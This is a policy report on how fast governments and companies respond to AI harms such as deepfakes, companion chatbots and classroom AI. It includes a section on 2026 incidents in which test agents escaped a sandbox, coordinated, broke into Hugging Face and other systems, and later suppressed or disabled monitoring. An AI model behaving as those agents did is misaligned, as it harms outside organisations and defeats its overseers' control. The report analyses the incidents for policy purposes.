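In the top row, the slowdown raises the expected number of useful warnings from zero to two. One may be enough if it leads to an effective response. If the warnings come at random, there is an 86% chance of at least one in time. But if people dismiss three of every four as bugs or misuse, the expected number falls to a half, and the chance of at least one in time falls to 39%. Teaching investigators to recognise a warning could therefore help as much as extra months.

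With a three-year lag, the same slowdown gives no useful warnings, although eight would arrive during the two-year window instead of four. Progress would have to run at less than a third of its original pace for any to come early enough, or less than a sixth if the lag were the six years that campaigners expect for a large reform. Cutting the lag to one year would give four useful warnings in a two-year window. As in the earlier calculation, a lag that grows as progress slows can also cancel the benefit.

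Slowing therefore helps most when the present window is a little shorter than the lag, the lag depends mainly on calendar time, and early failures are visible. It helps much less against a system that can hide its aims, because *r* may be close to zero however long the window lasts. If the window is already much longer than the lag, people would get useful warnings without a slowdown, though extra time would still bring more.

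The rate of warnings may depend on the pace of progress. If new abilities cause most of the failures, slower progress spreads the same number of failures over a longer time. In the example, *r* would fall from four to two as the window doubled to two years. With a 1.5-year lag, that would leave one useful warning instead of two, compared with none in the one-year window. Slower deployment could reduce *r* further, because fewer people would be using the systems in situations that their developers never tested. If *r* fell to one, the two-year window would leave an expected half a warning in time. Some of the missing warnings would be harms that never happened, but others would be faults that stayed hidden until a more capable system reached the public.

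## How quickly have societies acted on deepfakes, companion chatbots and AI in schools?

Some harms from AI are already familiar to the public, and how long societies took to respond to them is documented. The table follows the same steps as the one for the internet and social media. Choosing the first harm again required judgement, and in every row authorities could act under older laws.

| Problem | First documented harm | First company change | First binding rule | First enforcement |
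|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes (US) | 2017, fake videos of actresses | February 2018, Reddit closes the forum | Virginia, 2019; Take It Down Act, May 2025 | August 2024, San Francisco sues websites under older laws |
| Tools that make them (EU) | 2023, images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain | January 2026, X limits its Grok chatbot | AI Act ban, applied from December 2026 | July 2024, Spanish youth court, under older laws |
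| Companion chatbots and minors (US) | February 2024, death of Sewell Setzer III | October 2024, Character.AI adds safety features | New York, November 2025; California, January 2026 | 2026, state lawsuits under older laws |
| Chatbots in schoolwork (US) | December 2022, first cheating cases | January 2023, OpenAI releases a detector | Tennessee, 2024, schools must adopt AI policies | From 2022, teachers apply older cheating rules |

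### Sexual deepfakes

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit forum where users posted pornographic videos altered to show Hollywood actresses. Reddit closed the forum within months, and a few states passed laws in 2019, but Congress did not act until 2025. Mondaq's *Federal And State Regulators Target AI Chatbots And Intimate Imagery* attributes the later laws to cases in 2024 and 2025 in which boys used AI to make naked images of girls at their schools. By then, making such images took no skill, because "nudify" websites would turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude.

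The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or made by AI. It also gave platforms a year to prepare to remove such images on request. Since May 2026, they have had to remove an image, along with any copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request or face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (National Law Review, *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline and opened a website for complaints. Removal limits the damage, but platforms have to act only after a victim has found the image and asked them to remove it.

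The European Union instead banned the tools used to make sexual deepfakes. The European Parliament had called for action in November 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into X, then made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. According to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), X announced limits in January and Parliament adopted the ban as part of its position in March. Politicians had a personal reason to hurry, since the fakes included Sweden's deputy prime minister, and a study by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation linked fifty members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, eleven months after the Grok images. It covers nudify sites and general image generators without adequate protections,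 with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

On that first day, nine of the ten nudify sites most visited from the EU were still online. Agora and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had tested all ten with a realistic AI-generated photograph. None refused it, and five produced a nude image for free. The ten sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. These results come from *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Die Grünen, a party that had campaigned for the ban. First-day results can show that most sites had not complied voluntarily, but not what fines would achieve.

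The authorities were not ready either. More than a year after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not named a regulator, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The European Commission was still taking comments on its guidelines for applying the ban, but it did question Google, Apple and Meta about nudify apps on their services, which could lead to an investigation.

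Regulators have had some success against individual companies. Australia's eSafety regulator formally warned the British-based operator of three popular nudify services in September 2025. By November the operator had blocked Australians, who had been making about 100,000 visits a month. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that another site blocked British users soon after Britain's regulator began investigating its age checks, but was still fined £50,000. Both regulators used existing general online safety laws. Nobody has published evidence on how many users moved to other sites, so the number of victims may have fallen by less than the number of visits.

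### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. It immediately announced new safety features, and a year later said it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths in those cases. OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025 after the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company.

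New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. SB 243 requires companion services to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. The duties for minors therefore don't apply when a service doesn't know a user's age.

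California replaced those duties in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Operators must now either determine each user's age by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. These protections include default limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies have lobbied to narrow such laws and are seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products.

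China moved at a similar speed. Its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable human-like custom agents as the date approached, so the rules changed products before regulators had penalised anyone.

It is too early to know whether any of these laws has made children safer. Companies' first annual reports under SB 243 are not due until 2027. Those reports will cover referrals to crisis services, which could rise because more children are in distress or because the companies are better at noticing. Enforcement has relied on older laws. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that it said posed as licensed medical professionals. By October the company was in bankruptcy, and 40 state attorneys general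 had filed a notice that any buyer would have to deal with its unresolved safety and privacy problems. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026) notes their concern about how quickly bankruptcy cases move. A court can therefore sell a product, along with its users' private conversations, before regulators finish investigating it.

### AI in schools

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, teachers caught students submitting essays it had written. New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the block in May. OpenAI offered a tool for detecting AI-written text, then withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate.

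Written AI policies spread through schools much more slowly than chatbots did. In a 2023 UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities, fewer than 10% had formal guidance on generative AI. In the United States, RAND found in 2025 that 45% of school principals reported a school or district policy on AI, and only 34% of teachers reported one covering academic integrity. More than half of students were already using AI for school. A few states now require policies, including Tennessee, which acted in 2024, and Ohio, which gave its districts until July 2026.

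A policy is also a poor measure of whether schools have adapted, because they may have been worrying about the wrong harm. Researchers at Stanford found that 60% to 70% of high-school students in 2023 admitted some form of cheating in the past month, no more than before ChatGPT. The effect on learning may matter more. In an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam without it than those who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. A rule against cheating would not have prevented the loss, because the students had permission to use the chatbot.

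### The EU AI Act as a test of general law

Legislators can also regulate AI in general before they know which harms will matter. The European Union tried this with its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. "High-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, face the strictest rules short of a ban.

| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – |
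| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties apply to makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can fine those makers | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Ban on nudify tools applies | December 2026 | 5 years 7 months |
| Main high-risk duties apply | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
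| High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The EU postponed the last two dates, originally August 2026 and August 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. Tasos Stampelos of Mozilla had warned in NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement* that compliance would depend on standards and guidelines still to come.

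Fast progress probably lengthened this lag. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original text barely considered. The earlier calculation allowed for a lag that stays fixed or grows when progress slows, but slower progress could shorten the lag if new technology keeps forcing drafters to start over.

The EU wrote its AI Act early but did not anticipate every harm. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists the Act's original prohibitions, which include social scoring and reading workers' emotions but not nudify tools, although sexual deepfakes were more than three years old when the Commission proposed the Act. The Act did make the later response faster, because Parliament could add a ban on nudify tools to an existing system of fines and regulators. The ban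 applied about a year after Parliament first called for action, but the missing regulators limit the advantage of having that system in place.

### A public-health approach to AI incidents

Tracking a harm over time, as health agencies track a disease, is a more systematic way to judge whether society is coping with it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines six phases. A type of incident may have no recorded cases, be rare, or be expanding rapidly without effective controls. It may then become endemic, persisting at a steady level, either unmitigated or mitigated, and finally become rare because controls work.

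Their data come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports. Incident counts can rise because a technology becomes more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists pay it more attention. The researchers adjusted for reporting delays, public interest (measured by Google searches) and use. They had no direct measure of deepfake use, so they counted how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They then used an algorithm to look for dates when the adjusted level of incidents shifted.

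A study of 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, including fraud as well as sexual images, found that they rose from March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. It classified deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated. By contrast, reports of accidents involving self-driving cars rose after prominent crashes and fell back within about a year. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, regulators knew which company was responsible and Uber suspended its tests, whereas nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous people have copied.

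The contrast is plausible, but the statistics behind it are weak. For self-driving cars, the database can be checked against official figures, because California requires companies to report collisions. The monthly counts from the two sources were barely correlated (0.12), and they led to the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Abraham and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot assign phases without experts to interpret the data. They also used judgement in labelling deepfakes. Under their standard six-phase rules, the label would have been "endemic and mitigated", but they chose the harsher one because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk. They link the 2022 shift to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared in 2023.

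They also compared the three months before and after 22 governance events. The adjusted risk fell sharply after TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020, but did not detectably change after the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety, or after the AI Act entered into force. They infer that measures work when applied at a point of control, such as a platform. But the database recorded only about 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around 2020, so the six months around TikTok's change would typically contain one or two. The AI Act result is even less informative, because none of the Act's prohibitions applied in the first three months.

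### Are the lags getting shorter?

Governments have acted faster on chatbots than they did on social media, but not on deepfakes. California's law on the design of online services for children, which a court later blocked, came about 16 years after Megan Meier's death. The state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, came about 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death. Congress took eight years to legislate on sexual deepfakes, and American platforms had no federal duty to remove them for nine years. Britain took about as long to go from Molly Russell's death to its first fine under the Online Safety Act.

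Chatbots had identifiable makers, which deepfake tools often lacked. Legislators could also reuse arguments about social media. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on the same day as a ban on features such as endless scrolling for users under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). Lawmakers may respond more slowly to a harm with no such precedent.

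The comparison also makes the response to companion chatbots look faster than it was, because it counts only the time to the first law. California replaced its rules for minors little more than eight months after SB 243 took effect. Nobody has yet shown that either version of the rules works in practice, so under the definition of a response lag, the lag for companion chatbots has not ended.

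## What changed after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, did harm that nobody had asked for, unlike deepfakes and companion chatbots, which do harm through the way people use them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. The label fits, because the damage was small and the same behaviour in more capable agents could do far more. The response from companies and governments is a test of whether people learn from such warnings.

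### Six weeks of missed signs

METR's August report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the break-in. They were trying to pass a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. About 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, so the break-in didn't raise their scores. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and also broke into OpenAI's internal systems.

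OpenAI could have caught its agents sooner. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and restarted the tests, but the leaders of that work did not know how much the agents had been cooperating. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, about six weeks after the first sighting. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). A new alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack, and it told the public on 21 July.

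The warning from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant also did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Slower progress might not have helped OpenAI much in those six weeks, since OpenAI already had the information. It would have helped if less pressure had made staff more willing to stop a test.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Meta and Google have disclosed breaches too. California alleges that OpenAI models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The agents' targets included a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hugging Face attack was therefore the first such harm that outsiders noticed, but probably not the first to happen.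 Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another to check its own records, though the timing is the only evidence for this.

### What followed, by date

| Date | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| 23 July | House members unveil a "kill switch" bill, and the FRONTIER Act goes to committee | 2 |
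| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | 9 |
| 4 August | News that 15 state attorneys general have told OpenAI to keep its records | 14 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 28 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their findings | 36 |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it has halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training | 41 |
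| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| 10–11 September | Senators of both parties question OpenAI | 51–52 |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | 66 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 70 |
| 30 September | An official confirms an FTC inquiry into AI companies | 71 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |
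| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for the accord's minimum controls | 194 |

OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing Astra, its most capable public model, to selected customers. The company attributed its stronger safeguards to the attack "and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model", so it might have made some of these changes without the attack.

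A second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press accounts differ on whether this escape or earlier probing of US government websites prompted the wider pause. OpenAI then shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

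In the summer, OpenAI stopped the tests about seven weeks after the first sighting of escaped agents. In September it took five days at most. The company had not yet learned to prevent this behaviour, but the faster response is what one would expect if it had learned to look for it. However, the September agent did much less, and one comparison proves little.

### Which responses did the attack cause?

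Several measures that look like responses to the attack came before it. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, a law on frontier AI safety, on 6 July, five days before the attack. California's SB 53 had passed by autumn 2025, when the technology industry was already fiercely opposing New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. California's SB 813, a plan for independent bodies to certify developers' safety measures, dates from early 2025, so the attack can at most have increased support for it.

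In June the federal government also asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review and imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading model from the public, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government lifted those controls around the start of July, so the most forceful federal intervention of the summer ended before the attack began. By late September the White House "apparently went in the other direction", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

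It is less clear whether the breaches led to the FTC inquiry. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the inquiry as part of the pressure that followed the summer's breaches. But Axios separately reported in September that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The breaches may have widened the inquiry without causing it.

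The attack probably hastened work in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which would set up federal oversight of the most advanced models, went to a House committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Two days is too short to write such a bill and find sponsors in both parties, and ArcaMax reported that one sponsor, Lori Trahan, had already released a bipartisan discussion draft on frontier AI in early June. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, though the bill might have arrived that week without the attack.

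The attack's clearest effects are the actions that officials said they took because of it. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating "in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his inquiry on 10 September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". He also cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those warnings had several causes besides the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack as one reason to slow the growth of capabilities.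 His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which would have worried him even without the attack.

The incidents also helped shape the White House accord. The companies promised four layers of checks: controls on models in training and in use, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, which is close to what happened in the summer's breaches. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". He had already rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Alberto also reports that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

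The US and Chinese governments did agree to set up a communication line for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that US officials had announced plans for the line before the leaders met. The attack gave the line a concrete use. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either country would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack if agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. In mid-November, an investor quoted in the same article was still asking what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

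### Public opinion before and after

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the attack. Early in the year, six in ten registered voters said this about the use of AI, according to a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast in a poll of 9–11 May, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed in its next poll, which ended on 1 June. In September, two months after the attack, an AP-NORC poll put the figure at 64%, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the seven-point drop from May probably means little. The polls show no surge in concern, perhaps because most people who could be persuaded already had been.

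Public support for regulation also predated the attack. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey from February and March, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Congress's earlier inaction was therefore not due to a lack of public support.

Voters may have come to care more about a view they already held. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November's midterm elections. But the finding combines AI with data centres, and some voters may have been thinking of electricity bills. Without a similar question from an earlier election, the poll also can't show how much of this concern was new, let alone how much came from the Hugging Face incident.

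### From October to December

In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. In November it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited both when he sued the company on 16 November, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops its models and to give up any profits from the practices he calls dangerous.

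Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may have been minor, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. Bonta also asks for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, so a court order would matter more. As with chatbots and deepfakes, the state is relying on older laws, here those on unfair competition and public nuisance.

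The new Congress could write new AI laws. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. On 4 December the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

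The accord now has deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to appoint an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The companies still choose what the minimum standards require, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

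Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

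### Did the warning work?

The case that the break-ins led to change is that companies responded quickly and openly. Within six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the company had delayed training and published an account of its own mistakes, and METR and Redwood Research had published an independent one. Meta, by contrast, left its 2020 study of Facebook users unpublished. Within ten weeks, six rival companies had promised outside audits, whereas the nuclear industry took nine months to set up INPO, its self-regulatory body. AI companies may share the nuclear companies' fear that one company's accident will hurt the others. But a power company that ignored INPO still faced a federal regulator that could shut down its plant, and no federal agency has a comparable standing power over AI models.

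In *'I told you so' will be too late*, a Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times, the columnist supports a slowdown but guesses that "nothing much will be done now", because competing companies can't restrain themselves and governments will use national security as an excuse. He thinks it is reasonable to suspect the companies' motives, since they might want relief from an expensive race, a cartel, or a way to head off outside regulation. He thinks a survivable disaster might quickly prompt action, as thalidomide did on British drug rules. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, so it lacked much of the harm that had moved legislators in earlier cases.

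The record so far supports the optimists on company behaviour but not on law. By early December the attack had changed what AI companies looked for and what they admitted in public. Congress had passed no law in response, and the companies could end their pauses when they chose. Less than five months is too short a time to call Congress's response a failure, and the election also got in the way. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) had described the chance of passing AI safety legislation before the vote as possibly remote, even though the attacks had drawn Congress's attention.

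AI has kept improving in the meantime. The accord's minimum controls are due 204 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, that length will have grown about 3.6-fold by then, compared with 1.9-fold at half the pace. Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers within 6 to 12 months of his September essay. This is one person's forecast, and he runs a company that sells these systems. The accord's deadline falls only about five weeks before the start of his 6-to-12-month range, and any delay would shrink that margin.

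## Does adaptation depend on elapsed time or on how widely AI is used?

Adaptation can depend on how AI is used rather than on elapsed time, so counting the days to a deadline may not show how much society will adapt. OpenAI ran many agents at once and found that they would work together to escape a test. A test of a single agent could not have shown this, however much time passed. If people discover harms mainly by using a technology, holding it back delays both the harms and what people learn from them.

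Learning by use means finding out about a technology's harms by deploying it more widely, while learning by waiting means finding out about them as time passes and the scale of use stays the same. A hospital that gives a diagnostic tool to 100 doctors instead of 10 will run into its faults sooner. If it keeps to 10 doctors and follows their patients for five years, it may learn whether earlier diagnosis saved lives.

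Wider use reveals rare faults sooner, but it doesn't speed up the discovery of harms that take years to develop. The one-in-a-million fault from the earlier example has a 95% chance of appearing within about seven hours in a product used 10 million times a day. At 100,000 uses a day, that takes about a month, and at 1,000 uses a day, about eight years. A moderate limit on use therefore delays the discovery of such faults by days or weeks, while a severe one can delay it by years. A study of whether children who grow up with chatbots write worse at 15 can't finish until the children turn 15, however many take part.

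### A two-year example

Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. At full scale, a safe technology is worth +1 a year to society and a dangerous one −6, with proportionally smaller effects at smaller scales. Nobody can reduce the scale after raising it, and next year's gains count as much as this year's.

Full use from the start has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 a year, or −0.8 over two years. Suppose instead that people begin at one-tenth scale and learn from this within a year whether the technology is dangerous. The expected loss in the first year is 0.04. In the second year, they expand a safe technology to full scale, which adds 0.8 on average. They cannot withdraw a dangerous one, but it stays at one-tenth scale, which subtracts 0.12 on average. The expected total over two years is 0.64.

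If people can learn only by using the technology, waiting through the first year is worth nothing, because they know no more at the end of it and still have no reason to start. If time alone reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 0.8, because people adopt it in the second year only if it is safe.

A trial may also teach people less than this. If the chance of catching a danger equals the scale of use, a trial at one-tenth scale exposes a dangerous technology only one time in ten. A year without bad news then lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 18%. Full use is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 14%, so people stay at one-tenth scale and lose 0.08 over the two years.

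| First-year choice | A one-tenth trial settles the question | The chance of catching a danger equals the scale | Time alone settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| One-tenth scale | 0.64 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| No use | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The best choice is a small trial in the first case, never starting in the second and waiting in the third. If people could withdraw a dangerous technology after a year, immediate full use would be worth 0.4 in all three cases. It would become the best choice in the second case, because only full use would be sure to expose the danger. Two people who agree on the odds and the stakes can therefore still disagree about a pause, because they have different views on how people learn and whether they can withdraw a technology.

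### Economists who assume waiting, and economists who assume use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn by waiting. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time that does not depend on how many sectors have switched, so each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. In the paper's worked example, half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces.

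They find that society should adopt slowly at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and speed up once it is fairly sure that none is coming. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The faster-growing technology takes longer because it would do more damage if it went wrong, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the growth still to come. On these assumptions, slower growth in capabilities would let society adopt AI everywhere sooner. The result reverses when the possible damage is small compared with output.

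The dates are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman started with a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median figure for existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, and assumed that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The chance of disaster then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. If the average were five years, the chance would fall to 8% after five years. They defend their assumption about learning by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early adoption might help people learn.

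Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes the opposite assumption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, sets the chance of detecting a harm equal to the share of people who adopt, as in the table's middle column. Write *b* for the yearly benefit of full adoption, *d* for the yearly damage if the technology is harmful, *μ* for the chance that it is, and *δ* for the weight on the second period. If people can reverse adoption, adopting fully at once is worthwhile when

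*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0, which means *μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

(The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the last denominator, but its expression for expected welfare gives a plus.) In the two-year example, *b* is 1, *d* is 7 and *δ* is 1, so full adoption is worthwhile up to a 25% chance of danger. Without learning, the limit would be 14%. If the chance is between 14% and 25%, society should accept an expected loss in the first year to find out whether the technology is safe.

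When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should be more cautious, because a mistake would be permanent. A slightly pessimistic planner may still want some adoption to learn from. If the chance of danger in the example were 15%, the best first-year scale would be about 47%, and the whole plan would be worth about 0.15. At 20%, it would be best not to start. Gans also points out that money spent on limiting damage lowers the value of learning by use, because it leaves less harm to avoid.

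He calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and thinks it works best when lab conditions resemble those outside, as with medicines and physical products. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have wider effects on behaviour once it is widely used.

Small trials can also be more informative than their size suggests. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that tests a product on a limited group. A test on *n* users has a probability of (*n*/*κ*)^*α* of being informative, where *κ* is the number of users needed to learn about the product's harms for certain and *α* is below 1. If *α* is 0.5, a test on 1% of *κ* users has a 10% chance of being informative, and a test on 25% has a 50% chance. They cite Anthropic's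 restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a company choosing such a test.

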